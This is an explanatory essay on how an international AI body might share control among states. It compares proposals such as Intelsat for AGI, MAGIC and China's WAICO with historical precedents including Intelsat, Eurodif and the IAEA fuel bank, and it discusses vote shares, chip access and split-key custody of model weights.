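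*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI and should also prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

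| Design | Who owns the models | Who votes | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The companies it buys from, or the Collaborative if it builds its own | Not specified | Poorly served countries, and perhaps states that accept safety rules |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Not specified | All signatories share the results, but few people work on the models |
| Bridge-power partnership | The partnership, on terms its founders choose | Left to the founders | Members, perhaps in proportion to what they contribute |
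| Intelsat for AGI | The project | Members, by shareholding, with a US majority | Members, with inducements for outsiders that cooperate |

Only MAGIC has an obvious place for China, since Hausenloy and colleagues hope that China and the United States will champion the project together. They don't say how either could outvote the other.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, not including the United States, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos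 and Indonesia among the signatories. The Arabic news site Arab48 adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

The agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" and "joint contribution for shared benefit". Xinhua's reports mention no jointly owned model, pool of chips or voting rule. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called the organisation an answer to the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same event that every nation needs a seat at the table. Besides the training places for developing countries, Xi's practical offer the day after the signing was cooperation with regional bodies such as the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek news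 report.

On this evidence, WAICO is closer to a diplomatic forum than a supplier. In July, China's state radio ran a headline calling for it to be fully operating as soon as possible (CRI, *Cina*, 2026), so it was not fully operating then, and it is unclear whether it has begun work since. Members that want compute still have to get it elsewhere. Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members, are among the five countries that have needed American licences for advanced chips since November.

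### How Intelsat shared control

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite network alone, but it chose to share one, mainly to win support in developing countries against the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Officials also feared that the American telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up the network with other nations. Telecoms companies and the public each received half its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

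The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Members invested in the system and paid to use it. In return, they received a share of the profits, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Members' companies could win contracts in proportion to their countries' investment, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality.

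Votes were allocated by expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of over 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places like Hawaii. The United States began with about 60% of the votes. New members could together receive no more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

That gave Washington a permanent veto, but for 14 kinds of major decision it also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% together, so at least one European country had to agree. For some decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so on these Europe could delay a decision but not stop it if the other three countries all sided with Washington. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

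Comsat cast the American votes, managed the whole system, and answered to its own shareholders. Europeans disliked this arrangement and complained that American companies won most of the contracts. They had considered a rival system in the early 1960s but realised that they lacked the technology. They did obtain an American commitment to renegotiate.

The talks opened in February 1969 and went through three conferences. A compromise from Japan and Australia helped break the deadlock in 1970, delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new terms took effect in February 1973.

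| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, agreed in 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Major decisions | The United States plus 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% in some cases after 60 days | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
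| Regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

Even with 40% of the vote, the United States could usually block a decision because the other members' 60% fell short of the required two-thirds. But it could no longer block one that nearly every other governor supported.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes give up a majority stake, but the United States gave it up to friendly countries, after the network had reached every inhabited continent and carried the broadcast of the 1969 moon landing. The Pentagon also had its own military satellites. An AI model that plans deliveries can also help plan an invasion, so a government would find it much harder to share civilian AI while keeping military AI to itself.

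### The rival stayed out, and allies built their own rocket

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, but votes there depended on use, and it made too few international telephone calls to have much say. In November 1971 it and eight allies founded their own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small. Unlike in Intelsat, each member had one vote, but the Soviet Union supplied the satellites, so its allies had little power over the service. A WAICO with equal votes and Chinese data centres would have the same weakness.

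China joined Intelsat in 1977, after it had fallen out with Moscow and mended relations with Washington. Its entry suggests that a communist government could accept an American-led supplier when it faced an enemy more threatening than the United States, but Beijing has no such enemy today.

When the United States and the Soviet Union moved their emergency hotline to satellites in the 1970s, they set up two circuits, one over Intelsat and one over Soviet satellites. Each government used the other's system, but neither relied on it alone. Rivals could probably accept a shared AI service more easily as a second source alongside their own.

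The United States also limited what it shared with its allies. France and West Germany built two communications satellites, both named Symphonie, but Europe's own rocket kept failing, so they asked the United States to launch the satellites. Washington agreed on condition that they use them only for experiments and not compete commercially with Intelsat. American rockets launched them in 1974 and 1975. European governments had already approved a new rocket, Ariane, in 1973. It first flew in 1979 and later won about half of the commercial launch market. The conditions on Symphonie strengthened the case for Ariane, though France had wanted an independent launcher anyway.

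Intelsat shared benefits among America's allies and many neutral countries, as it had promised, while America's main rival stayed out. It is much weaker evidence that such a body could work for the United States and China, because it never had to supply a country that its most powerful member was trying to hold back.

### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

A state that distrusts a supplier might ask to own part of it. Iran tried this with Eurodif, a company that France and several partners founded in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake through a joint company with France. The Shah had also lent $1 billion towards Eurodif's plant, and the arrangement entitled Iran to 10% of the plant's output.

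The plant, at Tricastin in southern France, opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear contracts, stopped paying and demanded its money back. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France replied that the contract had expired. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, with France agreeing to repay the loan with interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium.

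Iran had cancelled first and had no working reactor to fuel, so France didn't simply break its word. Even so, ownership gave Iran a claim to money but no power to make a plant in France ship uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. An AI body could produce the same result if a member owned shares in a model that ran only in the leader's data centres.

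Eurodif at least kept its technology secret from most of its investors. Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded, shared more of its technology among its partners. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch subcontractor and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. Ho and colleagues fear a similar leak from a Frontier AI Collaborative and consider excluding states that seem likely to use AI for war. The United States might well put China in that group.

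### A fuel bank that nobody has used

In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it at the market price if its normal supply fails, no other seller will step in, and it accepts the agency's safeguards. The agency's director general approves the release under rules its board has already set, so governments don't hold a new vote during a crisis. The money came from several governments and the American investor Warren Buffett.

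No country is known to have drawn on the bank, though it can be useful as insurance even if it is never used. The commercial uranium market has worked well enough that few countries needed that insurance, and there is little evidence that the bank persuaded any state to give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009, ten years before the bank opened, and Iran, whose distrust was deepest, kept enriching uranium.

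An AI version of the fuel bank could keep copies of commercial models and some spare compute, then release them to a customer that lost its supplier for political reasons. Enriched uranium keeps for decades, but a stored model that lost half its value every year would be worth only a quarter as much after two years. The reserve would therefore need regular deposits from companies that have strong reasons to hold back their newest models. A cut-off could also hit many customers at once, as the June order did, whereas the fuel bank is designed to help one country at a time.

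### Where the computers stand

Unlike Intelsat's satellites, which orbited beyond any host country's territory, data centres have to be built in some country, whose police can enter them. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a neutral location, but their example, Singapore, now needs American licences for advanced chips. Abecassis and colleagues prefer a few core sites in member countries and want the partnership to avoid foreign-owned compute, but their plan still assumes American chips. The United States could therefore restrict the body's growth even without a seat on its board.

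Each member could at least keep part of the compute at home. If a body had 500,000 chips and a member held its 10% share in its own territory, that member would still have 50,000 chips after a break with the other members. It could run existing models for years, but it might struggle to train a competitive new one. It would still be in a much better position than Iran was with Eurodif, whose enrichment equipment was all in France.

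China could also contribute its own chips, which Washington can't withhold in the same way. A body that ran on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware would be harder for either government to shut down, but less efficient than one that used a single kind of chip.

### Who holds the weights

If a multinational body gave every member a copy of its model, any member could misuse or leak it. Keeping a single copy would let whoever guarded it withhold access. As a compromise, the body could encrypt the model's weights and split the key into n pieces, so that any m pieces unlock the model and fewer than m reveal nothing about the key.

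Suppose that the largest bloc of countries that act together holds a pieces. The bloc can't unlock the model alone if a is less than m. It can't lock the others out if they hold at least m pieces between them. Both conditions hold only if

a < m ≤ n − a.

This is possible only when the largest bloc holds less than half the pieces. For example, let there be ten pieces and let any five unlock the model. The United States and its close allies hold four, China and its partners hold three, and neutral countries hold three. No bloc then controls the model. But Washington can press the neutral countries to side with it:

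| Pieces held by the US and countries that follow it | Can they unlock the model alone? | Can they lock China out? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes |

If two countries changed sides, Washington would have complete control. The threat is realistic, given how quickly SWIFT's European hosts and Malaysia's government responded to American pressure. A lagging state should therefore care less about how many members are formally neutral than about how much each depends on the leader. Bridge powers with their own chips and models would make better neutral holders than small states that need American licences. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree on withholding a model from everyone else.

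Splitting the key also protects the model's weights only while they are stored. Somebody has to decrypt them to run the model, and the operator might copy them then. Confidential computing reduces this danger, but the current version relies on Nvidia's chips and keys, which China already distrusts.

### Would the leader give up its majority?

Forethought's proposal to give the United States 52% of votes would fail the test above, because a majority lets it decide most questions alone. The proposal is meant to be one that Washington might accept, and it's probably realistic about that. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Intelsat's first voting formula wouldn't solve the problem either. If votes followed the location of AI compute, the United States would have about 75% and China 15%.

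Allies have a better chance of winning real influence than they had in 1964. Forethought argues that the United States depends on them more for AI than it did for satellites, because companies such as TSMC and ASML make things it can't yet replace. The allies could demand votes in return. The United States has no similar need for a Chinese partner in building AI, though it does need Chinese minerals and would gain from Chinese restraint.

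The closest precedent for joint ownership between rivals is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, including enrichment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors while its rival still had the world's only nuclear weapons. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

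MAGIC has the same problem with the order of events. China would have to stop its most advanced work at the start, then trust an organisation that depended on American chips. A smaller body that supplemented national programmes would require much less trust. It could begin with medical models, which Hausenloy and colleagues also put first, and let both countries continue their own work. It would do little to slow a race, but it could show whether the members kept their promises.

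The members of a multinational body would also have little time to agree on terms. Intelsat's members took four years to negotiate and ratify their final terms. If the compute behind the best models grows fivefold a year, it would grow more than 600-fold in that time. A rule that fixed each country's share at the start could be badly out of date before it took effect, and the leader might then refuse to ratify it.

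### Evidence from quarrels

The most useful historical evidence would come from a list of multinational suppliers since 1945, covering fuel, satellites, vaccines and other goods. Researchers could record whether deliveries continued during every serious quarrel between a member and the host country, and should compare each case with ordinary foreign contracts that faced a similar quarrel. If shared ownership rarely made a difference, Eurodif's failure to supply Iran would look typical. If it usually kept deliveries going, Iran's revolution and cancelled contracts would look like the better explanation for that failure.

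WAICO could provide evidence sooner, but its members would have to publish the voting rules and show whether a majority could bind China. The evidence would be stronger if the organisation owned Chinese model weights or chips outright and held some of them outside China. If other members could then keep using them over Beijing's objection, WAICO would be a supplier that no single state controls. If it offers only courses and conferences, the question will remain open.

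The test of the bridge-power plan is whether Washington would grant a long-term chip licence. It could promise by treaty to supply a partnership's chips for ten years, with no right to cancel over an unrelated dispute. If it refused, the partnership would depend on yearly permission unless it found another source of chips. Even if it agreed, the promise might not survive a quarrel. The promise would be more credible if a member defied the United States on something important and kept receiving chips.
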